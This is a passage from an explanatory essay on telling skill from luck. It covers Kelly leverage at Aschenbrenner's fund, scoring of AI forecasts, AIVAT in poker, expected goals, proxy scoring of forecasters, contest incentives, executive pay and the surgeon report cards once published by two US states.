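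Even a leverage of 2.2 was probably too high. By Brown's numbers, it gives the same typical half-year return as no borrowing, 15%, but raises the chance of losing half the money from 1% to 14%. If the true edge was below 27.5%, which would still be remarkable, 2.2 was more than twice the Kelly leverage.

This is why many professional investors bet less than the formula recommends. Half the Kelly leverage gives three-quarters of the growth with half the volatility. It also protects against overconfidence. If an investor's edge is half what she thinks, betting the full Kelly amount will grow her money no faster than holding cash. The Free Press quotes a warning to Aschenbrenner that "You never go full Kelly", but on Brown's numbers the fund had gone well past full Kelly. The formula also accounts for losses, although the Free Press describes full Kelly as seeking the highest return without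 any regard for them.

### Whether the forecast was right

None of this tells us whether Aschenbrenner's view of AI was wrong. Two years after the essay appeared, one public scorecard graded eight of its main predictions:

| Prediction | Grade in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| AI models outperform college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Computing power and algorithms keep improving at the recent pace | On track |
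| Investment heads towards a trillion dollars | On track, and ahead of his projections |
| Openly available models fade, leaving US companies with a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AI can do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts its own project to build such AI by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| AI rapidly improves itself between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives a country a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

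Graders had to make some debatable choices. Some readers disputed the one prediction marked wrong, because the best models were still private even though open ones were only three to six months behind. An earlier review, from March 2026, found the essay too optimistic about revenue. It had predicted that AI would earn $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the most generous estimate at the time was $60 billion. The essay also gave few exact probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. Still, it was a good forecast by the standards of public predictions about technology, at least on the questions that anyone could grade by then.

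Aschenbrenner's most clearly successful prediction, and the one closest to his fund's bets, was about investment. The Decoder notes that the construction boom was happening, but investors began to doubt that all the spending would pay off. The stocks fell even though he had been right about the spending. The fund then had to sell because of its debts, just before some of the stocks recovered, whereas an investor with the same opinions and no debt could have waited.

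Brown found something similar when he studied the investors who bet against US mortgages before the 2008 crash. Keeping their positions was harder than seeing that the mortgages were bad, because they had to pay for those positions for years before the crash came. Michael Burry, the best-known of them, nearly lost control of his trade when his own investors rebelled.

Aschenbrenner defended himself by saying that the fund suffered something like a bank run, with "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability". According to 张, in *“AI股神”致信投资者*, he blamed part of the loss on traders who deliberately bet against stocks associated with the fund. He also took full responsibility, and pointed out that the fund was still well up for the year and had produced excellent results over two years.

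The comparison with a bank run is a fair account of July. Prices fell partly because the fund had to sell, so the fall was weak evidence against his view of AI. The comparison is less convincing as a defence of the decision to borrow. A large fund with a few well-known positions and a lot of debt is an obvious target for other traders, and he could have known that in June. The risk of a run was part of the bet's prospects. The good result for the year doesn't excuse the borrowing either, because the fund's survival depended on finding a buyer overnight.

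Aschenbrenner seems to accept much of this. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports on a letter he sent in November. The fund had stopped borrowing and was hiring a chief risk officer, and he gave investors a new rule: "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." This rule limits the bet without requiring him to change his forecast, which had become more dramatic. But he also wrote that he might borrow again, at lower levels. Hedgeweek had reported days earlier, in *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, that he was already discussing new borrowing with banks.

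### Accurate forecasts and lopsided payoffs

Forecasting tournaments mostly ask yes-or-no questions, but the money someone makes or loses usually also depends on the size of the event. A yes-or-no bet has a fixed maximum loss, while most real risks don't, so one extreme event can matter more than all the others combined. In their 2013 paper *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, and Philip Tetlock of the Good Judgment Project warn that people often confuse yes-or-no bets with real risks.

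Suppose a trader sells the puts from Econbrowser's example for 750 dollars each. The index either crashes to 1,000, in which case she pays 15,000 dollars per put, or stays above 1,150, in which case she pays nothing. She thinks the chance of a crash is 3%, so she expects to make 750 − 0.03 × 15,000 = 300 dollars on each put. The true chance is 7%, so she will lose 300 dollars per put on average, even though she makes a profit 93% of the time.

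She looks fine as a forecaster, because her error of four percentage points adds only 0.0016 to her expected Brier score. Her disadvantage against a perfect forecaster would reach two standard deviations only after about 650 questions. But this error, too small to detect in a tournament, has turned selling puts from a profitable business into one that loses money on average. The person who buys her puts loses money 93% of the time but comes out ahead on average.

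The yes-or-no question also doesn't measure how far the index falls. If the index fell to 800 instead of 1,000, the seller would owe $35,000 instead of $15,000, but a forecaster who had given a 3% chance to a fall below 1,150 would get the same Brier score in both cases.

Tournament organizers can partly fix this by asking about several index levels, such as 1,150, 1,000 and 800, and using the log score. Together, the answers would indicate roughly how large the losses might be. But the lowest levels matter most to the seller, and the index will almost never fall that far, so even a long list of scored forecasts will contain very little evidence about who is good at estimating the chance that it does.

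## Whether prospective measures predict later results better than past results do

When results contain so little evidence, a judge can try a prospective measure, which ignores how each case turned out and so avoids much of the luck in results. But such a measure helps in choosing people only if it predicts how they will do later, ideally better than their past results do. Researchers have tested this in games, sports and forecasting.

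### Taking the luck out of poker

In 2015 four professional poker players played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. The program lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin. (The big blind is a forced bet that sets the scale of the stakes.) But *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as only on the edge of statistical significance.

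Their method, AIVAT, corrects each hand for luck. Suppose Kate has an 80% chance of winning a 100-chip pot on the last card and otherwise gets nothing. Her position is worth 80 chips on average, but her result will be 100 or 0. A computer given these odds can subtract 20 chips for good luck if she wins and add 80 for bad luck if she loses, crediting her with 80 either way.

The computer doesn't need accurate values to give an unbiased estimate. Suppose it values a winning card at 70 chips and a losing card at 10. Before the card comes, the expected value is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 10 = 58. A winning card is 12 better than that, so the computer subtracts 12 from her 100 chips and credits her with 88. A losing card is 48 worse, so it adds 48 to her 0 chips and credits her with 48. Her average credit is 0.8 × 88 + 0.2 × 48 = 80, which is still correct, and its standard deviation is 16 chips instead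 of 40. The estimate is unbiased because the corrections average zero whatever values the computer uses, though they remove less of the luck when the values are bad.

Earlier methods corrected for the cards in this way. But good players also randomize some of their choices, for example by bluffing with a certain hand 30% of the time. If researchers know a program's exact strategy, AIVAT corrects for the luck in its choices in the same way. It also averages over the other hands the program might have held when it made the same bets, since an opponent who couldn't see its cards would have acted the same way.

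Burch and colleagues tried this on a million computer-played hands of two-player Texas hold'em. The standard deviation fell by 68%, from 26.0 chips a hand to 8.1, so a match needs only about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. At that rate, 8,000 hands would have been as informative as Claudico's 80,000. A newer version needs even fewer hands. *PokerSkill* (2026), which tests language models at poker, reports that 5,000 adjusted hands are as informative as about 150,000 unadjusted ones.

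*Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) recounts that the program Pluribus lost money overall in its experiment against human experts, but that the AIVAT correction reversed the verdict and showed it was superhuman. Kim and Sandholm also show how someone could abuse the method. The corrections average zero only if the researchers choose the card values before they see the hands. When Kim and Sandholm fitted the values to the Pluribus hands afterwards, all 14 players appeared to win by more than two big blinds a hand, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. By fitting other values, they could make any given player appear to have won or lost.

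Used properly, AIVAT estimates the same average as the chip count with much less noise, so it should predict a player's later winnings better as long as nobody changes strategy. It starts from the chips players actually won, so it isn't purely prospective. It also benefits from exact knowledge of each card's probability, which is rare outside games.

### Expected goals in soccer

Analysts can use thousands of earlier shots to estimate the probability that a shot will go in, based on its distance, its angle, whether it was a header and so on. A team's expected goals, or xG, is the sum of these probabilities for all its shots. A team whose three shots had chances of 40%, 20% and 10% has an xG of 0.7, no matter how many went in.

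*Optimizing the Prediction Process* (Heuer and Rubner, 2014) uses coin tosses to explain why a soccer team's chances might predict its later goals better than its past goals do. The same argument works with soccer numbers. Suppose a team gets 100 chances in each half of a season and every team scores from 25% of its chances. The team's goals in the second half will vary unpredictably around 25, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 4.3. This variation is the only source of error in a prediction of 25 based on the number of chances. A prediction based on goals in the first half also includes the luck from that half, which raises the typical error to 6.1.

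Judging a football team by its chances rather than its goals works only if teams are about equally good at converting chances. In 16 seasons of Germany's top division, teams' conversion rates ranged from about 15% to 35% over a season, but Heuer and Rubner estimated that only about a sixth of the variance came from differences in skill and the rest was luck. A team's goal difference in the first half of a season had a correlation of 0.56 with its goal difference in the second half, and its difference in chances had a much higher correlation.

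Their list of chances came from a sports magazine, and a reporter may be readier to call something a chance if it ended in a goal. Anzer and Bauer (2021), in *A Goal Scoring Probability Model for Shots*, left a similar human rating out of their model for this reason. They used the positions of the players and the ball for 105,627 shots in Germany's top two divisions. Over seven seasons, a team's xG so far predicted its goal difference for the rest of the season better than traditional measures did, especially between the 10th and 20th rounds. (Both authors worked for German football bodies.)

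Mead, O’Hare and McMenemy (2023), in *Expected goals in football*, made a direct comparison with goals in one season of Europe's five biggest leagues.

| Team's average over six matches | Correlation with goals per match over the next six |
|---|---|
| Shots | 0.46 |
| Goals | 0.47 |
| xG from the company StatsBomb | 0.50 |
| The researchers' own xG | 0.57 |

StatsBomb's expected goals (xG) predicted later results only slightly better than goals did. The researchers' own version did clearly better, but it also used players' market values and teams' transfer spending, so some of its advantage may come from information about teams' wealth.

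xG also gives no credit for an attack that breaks down just before anyone shoots. *Beyond Expected Goals* (2025) covers three seasons of the English Premier League and finds that measures based on how likely a shot was to happen predicted later scoring better than standard xG did. How often a team gets into shooting positions seems to be steadier than the quality of its shots.

For individual strikers, goals contain information that xG leaves out. *Teamwork and Spillover Effects in Performance Evaluations* (2024) finds that, among players with the same xG, those who scored more had higher expert ratings for shooting, but not for other abilities. The experts had probably seen some of those goals, so their ratings aren't fully independent evidence.

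Anzer and Bauer's model was almost exactly right on average, predicting 151.6 goals from 1,357 new shots when players scored 150. But in the 2019/20 season, Borussia Dortmund's Jadon Sancho scored 17 goals from 53 shots with a total xG of 8.5. If the model had been right about each of those shots, the standard deviation of his total would have been at most 2.7 goals, so he scored more than three standard deviations above his xG. He was the most extreme case on a list of top scorers, so luck is a more plausible explanation than the size of that gap suggests. Still, a club that looked only at his xG could have overlooked an excellent finisher.

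### Beating the closing odds

Closing-line value, a prospective measure used in sports betting, compares the odds a bettor took with the final odds before the event starts. Suppose Liam bets a dollar at odds of 2.10, so he gets back $2.10 if he wins, and the odds fall to 2.00 by kick-off. If the bookmaker takes no margin, odds of 2.00 imply a 50% chance of winning. By that estimate, his bet had an expected profit of 0.5 × 2.10 − 1 = 0.05, or 5 cents, whether or not he wins.

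Bookmakers take a margin, and a bettor who ignores it will overestimate how good his bets are. If both sides of an even match close at 1.91, someone who bet at 1.95 beat the closing odds but still expects to lose 2.5 cents per dollar bet.

Prospective measures are attractive because they can detect skill from fewer bets. Suppose Liam's true edge is 3%. He wins or loses about a dollar on each one-dollar bet at roughly even odds, so his expected profit reaches two standard deviations only after (2/0.03)², or about 4,400 bets. If his closing-line value also averages 3%, with a standard deviation of 8% per bet, its expected total reaches two standard deviations after (2 × 0.08/0.03)², or about 28 bets.

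This saving is real only if the closing odds are accurate. Heuer and Rubner cite research in which bookmakers' odds predicted matches better than statistical models, and the models did better than experts. This research is a good reason to trust the odds in general, but it doesn't test whether bettors with high closing-line value go on to make money. If Liam has followers who copy his bets, the odds will move his way after he bets even if he knows nothing.

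### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Proxy scoring applies the same idea to forecasters. It measures the squared distance between someone's forecast and a good crowd forecast, so it can be calculated before the outcome is known. Lower scores are better. If the crowd forecast is 70%, Maya's forecast of 65% gets a proxy score of 0.05² = 0.0025 and Nick's forecast of 40% gets 0.3² = 0.09.

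Scoring people against a crowd's forecast can take fewer questions than scoring them against outcomes, because single outcomes are noisy. If the true probability is 70%, the outcome typically differs from it by √0.21, or 0.46, while a crowd's forecast might differ by only 0.1. If the crowd's errors are as often too high as too low and are unrelated to Maya's or Nick's errors, luck affects the comparison between them proportionally less, so it takes 0.21/0.01 = 21 times fewer questions. Real crowds are unlikely to meet both conditions.

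Reciprocal scoring instead asks people to predict another skilled group's forecast. If the group's forecast is 20%, a prediction of 25% has a squared error of 0.0025 and a prediction of 50% has a squared error of 0.09. A forecaster who privately believes 10% but expects the group to say 20% should answer 20%. Her answer therefore depends partly on how well she understands the group, which isn't quite what we want to know. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe reciprocal scoring mainly as a way to motivate forecasters, and couldn't include it in their comparison of measures because their data contained no such predictions.

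### What predicts a forecaster's later accuracy

Atanasov and Himmelstein made that comparison using 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters who had worked alone. They randomly split each person's questions in half and checked how well measures from one half predicted accuracy on the other. The test scores came from separate tests.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.74 |
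| Closeness to the crowd, all forecasts | 0.60 |
| Closeness to the crowd, first forecasts only | 0.52 |
| Changing forecasts in smaller steps | 0.45 |
| Changing forecasts more often | 0.32 |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge tests | 0.10 |
| Rating oneself an expert | 0.00 |

Past accuracy was clearly the best predictor. The random split may overstate its predictive power, because both halves came from the same period. The correlation between people's accuracy rankings in one season and the next was only about 0.4. Earnings rankings in the project's prediction markets correlated even less across successive seasons, at 0.25 in one comparison and 0.18 in another.

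Closeness to the crowd did well for a measure that uses no outcomes, but it predicted accuracy less well than past accuracy did. It was nonetheless steadier, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two halves, compared with 0.74 for accuracy, so it must partly measure something else. Its correlation with accuracy, corrected for noise in both measures, is estimated at 0.60/√(0.81 × 0.74), or about 0.78. Even an unlimited number of closeness scores would therefore be an imperfect guide to a forecaster's underlying accuracy.

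On the same assumptions, past accuracy would have predicted later results as well as closeness to the crowd did with only a third as many questions. With a little over half as many, it would have predicted them better than closeness to the crowd measured on any number of questions. So proxy scores are most useful when few questions have resolved.

Prospective measures can still improve predictions once past results are available. When Atanasov and Himmelstein combined the measures in a statistical model, the closeness of people's first forecasts on new questions to the crowd's had about as much weight as their accuracy on old questions. The best forecasters tended to start near the crowd but with more confident probabilities, and then to make frequent small changes.

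Himmelstein and colleagues studied how to judge forecasters at the start of a tournament, when no one has a record yet. They used two seasons of a later IARPA tournament, one with volunteers and one with paid online workers. They took the volunteers' records from the first 60 questions to resolve, and the workers' records from the first 150. They then predicted who would be most accurate on the last questions of each season.

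| Prediction based on | Correlation, volunteers | Correlation, paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and questionnaires | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Past record, adjusted for difficulty | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Past record, also adjusted for timing | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Tests and the fully adjusted record | 0.39 | 0.54 |

The tests did not improve predictions based on a fully adjusted record. Adjusting for timing, so that people who forecast late don't look better than they are, helped in both groups.

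Tests were useful at first, but information from the tournament predicted better once about 20 questions had resolved. Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts a person had made was initially the most useful part of that information, and past accuracy overtook it only after about 40 questions. The number of forecasts probably reflects how often people revised them, since the model counted the number of different questions separately. Among the paid workers, who had to make at least five forecasts per session, accuracy was the better predictor from the start.

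Rating forecasters' written explanations is the prospective measure closest to judging a decision by its reasoning. In two sets of tournament data that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, forecasters who more often compared the event with similar past cases were more accurate (correlations of 0.18 and 0.32), as were those who wrote longer explanations (0.12 and 0.22). So a board with only ten acquisitions to judge by has some reason to read what its executives wrote beforehand, but it shouldn't expect to learn much from it.

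### Checking whether probabilities fit together

A judge can also test a forecaster without a crowd or an outcome, by checking whether its answers to related questions are consistent. An AI system that gives two rival candidates a 60% chance each of winning the same election has made a mistake, whoever wins. If it would pay 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a given candidate wins, someone could sell it one on each candidate for a total of $1.20 and owe at most $1. The guaranteed profit of at least 20 cents measures the inconsistency. Other checks use the fact that an event can't be less likely to happen by 2030 than by 2028, or that two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone.

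These checks suit AI systems because a program can write thousands of related questions and the system can answer them the same day. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it and found that more consistent systems tended to have better Brier scores. Consistency is therefore useful for telling strong systems from weak ones. It is less clear that it would separate two systems of similar ability, since better models tend to be better at most things, including arithmetic with probabilities.

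Atanasov and Himmelstein describe similar evidence for people, from a study in which 75 forecasters took an 18-question test of whether their probabilities were consistent with each other. Their scores had a correlation of 0.50 with their accuracy on 11 real questions. With so few people, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.65, but even 0.3 would mean the test predicts accuracy as well as most intelligence tests do.

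Consistency is much easier to achieve than accuracy, though. A forecaster who gives 90% to a candidate whose true chance is 10%, and 10% to the rival, passes the first check. A developer could also adjust a system's answers until they add up, without improving its knowledge of elections.

### Being right when the crowd is wrong

The main objection to proxy scores and closing-line value is that they penalize people who are more accurate than the crowd. Suppose the crowd says 70% on a series of questions where the true chance is 90%. Maya says 90% every time and Nick copies the crowd. Maya's proxy score is 0.04 and Nick's is a perfect 0, even though her expected Brier score is 0.09 and his is 0.13.

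Asking more questions of this kind would only make the proxy scores look more conclusive. Results would correct the mistake fairly quickly, because Maya's expected lead in Brier score reaches two standard deviations after about 36 questions. Closing-line value can similarly misjudge a bettor whose information never reaches the market. If the odds stay at 2.00 on a team with a 55% chance of winning, his closing-line value is zero while his true edge is 10%.

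Atanasov and Himmelstein accept that proxy scores may miss accurate forecasters with unusual views. In one study they review, the scores were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than good ones. That makes sense, because someone whose forecasts are far from a good crowd's is usually wrong, while someone whose forecasts are close may be excellent or may just be copying. An organizer could therefore use proxy scores to drop the weakest forecasters early and wait for results before choosing the best.

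Expected goals have a similar weakness. If the model undervalues a kind of chance that a team regularly creates, the team will look lucky year after year. AIVAT avoids this problem because its corrections average zero even when its value estimates are wrong, but this requires knowing the exact odds of every card.

For forecasters, one way to avoid the objection is to use a contribution score, which measures how much less accurate the crowd's forecast would have been without a particular person. Atanasov and Himmelstein imagine 20 equally skilled forecasters, of whom 19 make the same forecast and one disagrees. Proxy scoring would rank the dissenter last. A contribution score could rank her first if she knew something the others didn't, but nobody can calculate it until the events have happened.

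## What people do when they are ranked or paid by each measure

In the Good Judgment Project, closeness to the crowd's forecasts predicted accuracy fairly well, but forecasters weren't paid for it. If an organizer started paying for closeness, people could simply copy the crowd, and a good score would soon be poor evidence of skill. Measures based on results, risk-adjusted results and prospects all have some version of this problem.

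### Prizes for coming first

A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only from people who want the best expected score. Someone competing for a single prize wants to finish ahead of the others, and may have a better chance of doing so by reporting a forecast very different from what they believe.

Suppose Olivia's total Brier score is 0.10 worse than Paul's with one question left. Both think the event has a 60% chance, and Paul will say so. If Olivia also says 60%, she can't catch him. If she says 100% and the event happens, she scores 0, he scores 0.16, and she wins. Exaggerating raises her chance of winning from zero to 60%, even though it worsens her expected score on the question from 0.24 to 0.40.

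The leader has the opposite incentive. If Paul could guess what Olivia would say, he could copy it and be sure to win. MacKay did something similar when he was leading his department's World Cup contest with a few games to go. He replaced his own probabilities with more cautious ones, which turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities that his closest rival was using.

MacKay recommends collecting every forecast before the first match. That stops people from reacting to the standings, but they can still improve their chances of winning by misreporting their beliefs. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters who believe an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both are honest, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she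 says 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, so she thinks she has an 80% chance of winning.

Andrew Landgraf used this approach to win a 2017 contest to forecast US college basketball games on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. He modeled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five, which earned prizes.

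Threshold bonuses cause the same problem. Suppose a weather forecaster gets a bonus on any day when her Brier score is below 0.05. If she believes the chance of rain is 70% and says so, she scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, so she can't earn the bonus. If she says 80% instead, she scores 0.04 and earns the bonus whenever it rains. MacKay therefore says that a forecaster's bonus should be proportional to the score.

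### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly better than lying. There are infinitely many probabilities a forecaster could state but only a few possible winners, so many lies make no difference to who wins. They propose a lottery instead. With n forecasters and one event, each forecaster's chance of the prize is

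chance = (1/n) × (1 + other forecasters' average Brier score − own Brier score).

Everyone starts with an equal chance of winning, and a forecaster's chance rises in proportion to the fall in her Brier score. She therefore has the best chance when she reports what she believes, because that gives her the best expected score. In the example with two forecasters, the one who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80% and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%.

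The drawback is that luck mostly decides who gets the prize. With n forecasters, none can have more than a 2/n chance of winning, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of 100 has at most a 2% chance. Witkowski and colleagues' second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent events, the best forecaster is almost certain to win, but the number needed can be enormous. Ordinary scoring needed 400 questions with even chances to put a perfect forecaster two standard deviations ahead of one who is always off by 0.1. By the same standard, the lotteries would need about 40,000 questions if those two were the only entrants, and nearly 8 million in a field of 100.

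In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no significant competition that has used such a lottery. They propose scoring people against the best crowd forecast that organizers can construct once they know the outcomes, such as the average forecast of the most accurate entrants. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who said 6% gets a very poor Brier score of 0.88, but a very good score of 0.0004 against a best crowd forecast of 4%. In data from real tournaments, this method predicted people's scores on other questions better than ordinary scoring did.

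The method always picks the same winner from the same forecasts, which organizers like, but Srinivasan and colleagues haven't proved that it makes people report honestly. They did prove that honest reporting can be every forecaster's best strategy if organizers score forecasts against the true probabilities, so scoring against a reference closer to those probabilities should help. A forecaster who knows something the most accurate entrants don't could still lose points for using that knowledge.

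### Chief executives and the price of oil

Company boards also reward raw results. Oil companies are a good test of whether boards pay for luck, because their executives don't control the world price of oil. In 2001 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that chief executives' pay responded as much to changes in company value caused by oil prices as to those in general.

Davis and Hausman (2018), in *Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?*, found a similar pattern at 78 US oil and gas companies between 1992 and 2016. When oil prices raised a company's value by 10%, its executives' pay rose by about 2%. Bad luck also lowered their pay. Oil fell from nearly $100 a barrel to just over $30 between January 2014 and January 2016, and chief executives at 30 large companies lost an average of more than half a million dollars in yearly pay.

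One explanation is that executives have too much influence over their own pay. In line with this, Davis and Hausman found that oil prices affected pay more at companies with more insiders on the board, and that pay rose more when prices went up than it fell when they went down. But this asymmetry may not hold in other industries. Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, tested for it in more than 200 ways at large US companies and found no sign that boards reward good luck more than they punish bad luck. They reproduced an earlier study's finding of such a difference, but it disappeared in data from 2002 to 2014 and when they made small changes to the method.

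A sensible board might also pay for luck because it could otherwise lose its chief executive to a company that mistakes luck for skill. Amore and Schwenen found in *The Value of Luck in the Labor Market for CEOs* that lucky chief executives go on to better-paid jobs elsewhere.

Luck and skill can be hard to separate even in principle. Hummels, Munch and Zhang (2026), in *Using Global Shocks to Understand the Level and Structure of Executive Compensation*, found that more able Danish chief executives gained more from favorable trade shocks and lost less from bad ones. If a board subtracts the full effect of trade shocks on the company's value, it will also subtract some of the effect of the chief executive's skill.

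### Paying for results when effort is hidden

Someone can be right to withhold a bonus from a person they think did nothing wrong. Holmström explains why in his Nobel lecture in economics, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016).

Suppose Rosa hires Sam to win a contract. Working hard would raise his chance from 50% to 80%, but the extra effort is worth it to him only for at least $6,000. Rosa can't see how hard he works. If she pays a flat wage, he has no financial reason to work hard. If she adds a bonus of slightly more than $20,000 for winning, hard work raises his expected pay by slightly more than 0.3 × $20,000 = $6,000, so he works hard.

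Rosa can do this calculation too, so she knows in advance that Sam will work hard, and she learns nothing new about his effort from the result. If he loses the contract, she knows he was unlucky. She should still withhold the bonus, because he would have no reason to work hard if he got it either way.

Paying Sam by results exposes him to risk he can't control, so if he dislikes risk, Rosa must pay him more on average to take the job. If she could verify his effort, a fixed wage would be cheaper. So the argument for paying by results is weaker in jobs where an employer can observe the employee's decisions.

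Under Holmström's informativeness principle, pay should depend on a piece of information only if it adds to what the employer can learn about the person's actions. He illustrates this with home insurance. A break-in is evidence that the owner took too few precautions, but if precautions don't affect how much a thief takes, the size of the loss adds no evidence about them. So the owner should pay a fixed amount after any break-in, and the insurer should pay the rest.

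By the same principle, a board should usually subtract the part of a company's gains that its competitors also made. But Holmström wouldn't completely remove the effect of oil prices from executives' pay. Executives decide how much to invest as the price changes, and they would make worse decisions if their pay didn't depend on it.

People rewarded for measurable results can also neglect work that is harder to measure. The bank Wells Fargo heavily pressured its branch managers to sell more products to each customer, and some opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The fake accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and badly damaged its reputation. In Atlanta, investigators found cheating at 44 of 56 schools on a 2009 test that officials used to judge schools. Holmström concludes that when part of a job is hard to measure, employers should often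 weaken the rewards for the part they can measure.

### When states published surgeons' death rates

Correcting for risk is supposed to protect surgeons who take on the sickest patients. In December 1990 New York began publishing hospitals' risk-adjusted death rates for heart bypass surgery, and it added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Early studies of New York's figures reported dramatic improvements in care.

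But a surgeon can often see dangers that aren't in the records. Suppose 100 people need a bypass. Eighty have a 2% chance of dying if they have the operation. The other 20 have a 10% chance with the operation and a 20% chance without it, but their records look the same as everyone else's. If surgeons operate on all 100, they can expect 3.6 deaths. If they refuse the 20 sickest, their expected death rate falls from 3.6% to 2%, but total expected deaths rise to 5.6, because 4 of the people they turned away would be expected to die.

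Surgeons may avoid sick patients even if the risk adjustment is right on average. The number of deaths among 100 patients has a standard deviation of 1.4 if each patient has a 2% risk of dying, and 3 if each has a 10% risk. A surgeon with sicker patients is therefore more likely to rank near the bottom through bad luck, and the damage to her reputation may outweigh anything she could gain from equally good luck.

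In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for this behavior in records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. They followed everyone hospitalized with a heart attack, including those who never had surgery, because surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack. They then compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.

The patients who got bypasses in the two states were about 4 to 5% less sick than earlier bypass patients, measured by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year, but heart attack patients as a whole were no less sick than before. The share of heart attack patients who got a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%. All of the increase was among patients who hadn't been in hospital in the year before their heart attack.

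Patients who had been in hospital that year did worse. Their chance of returning with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4%, and their chance of another heart attack rose by 0.5 points, from 5.5%. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because one version of the analysis found an increase of 0.8 points but another, which assumed a different starting date, found no significant change. Hospitals also spent about 5 to 6% more on these patients, compared with about 4% more on heart attack patients in general.

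In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the published figures had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

Sicker patients also moved towards teaching hospitals, which may treat them better, but Dranove and colleagues found that the harm outweighed any such benefit "at least in the short run". Their data end only two years after Pennsylvania started publishing, too early to capture slow improvements in surgery. They also assume that the two states would otherwise have followed the same trends as the rest of the country. When they used only New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland for comparison, the rise in spending was no longer significant, but the sicker patients still had more heart failure.

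Chen and Meinecke later concluded that public report cards lead surgeons to select patients and also improve quality, according to Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012). Measuring outcomes for everyone with the disease, as Dranove and colleagues did, would make it harder for hospitals to benefit from turning patients away.

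### Choosing questions and copying the crowd

Forecasters can turn away difficult cases too. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, calculate which questions a forecaster should skip to protect her average Brier score. If her average is 0.16, she should skip every question whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that probability exactly, because her expected score on it would be worse than 0.16.

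Scoring people against others doesn't fully solve this. If the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows the event won't happen, she can beat the crowd by only 0.0025. If she usually beats it by more, answering will lower her average even though her information is correct.

Adding up these leads instead of averaging them removes the reason to skip such questions, but it can reward copying. Suppose two other people say 40% and 80%, and the platform compares each forecaster's Brier score with the average of the others' scores. Someone who copies the crowd's average forecast of 60% scores 0.04 better than their average, whether or not the event happens. In 2021 a forecaster then in the top 50 on Metaculus thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by entering the crowd's median on every question.

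Relative scores also discourage people from sharing what they know, because a useful comment helps their rivals. Sempere and Lawsen noticed that most forecasts on Good Judgment Open had blank comments. People may even spread false information. In 2017 an unknown group calling itself Delphi Analytica published a dubious poll that showed the musician Kid Rock leading a US senator. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on the senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. The group may have wanted attention more than profit, but the fall shows how much a trader could gain from a fake poll.

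### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

A forecaster can also exploit a calibration test, even though it compares her probabilities with what happened and doesn't depend on her rivals. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that someone who knows nothing about the weather can become almost perfectly calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does.

A later version of the method is easy to follow. Suppose Tom forecasts rain in multiples of 10% and keeps a tally for each number. It has rained on three more of his 40% days than it should have, and on three fewer of his 50% days, so today he tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50%.

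| Today's weather | If he says 40% | If he says 50% | Average change in total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Error grows by 0.6 | Error shrinks by 0.5 | +0.05 |
| Dry | Error shrinks by 0.4 | Error grows by 0.5 | +0.05 |

His total error grows by an average of only 0.05 a day, half the gap between the two forecasts. He can make this growth as small as he likes by using finer steps, such as multiples of 1%. If the two tallies are unequal, he uses a weighted coin. If one of his numbers is already about right, he uses that one. Otherwise he can always find a suitable pair, because 0% can only be too low and 100% can only be too high, so at least one number that is too low must be next to one that is too high.

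Tom needs the coin because, without it, an opponent who knew his method could keep him badly calibrated forever by making it rain whenever he put the chance of rain below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise.

The method doesn't help Tom tell wet days from dry ones, so his Brier score will usually be much worse than a real expert's.

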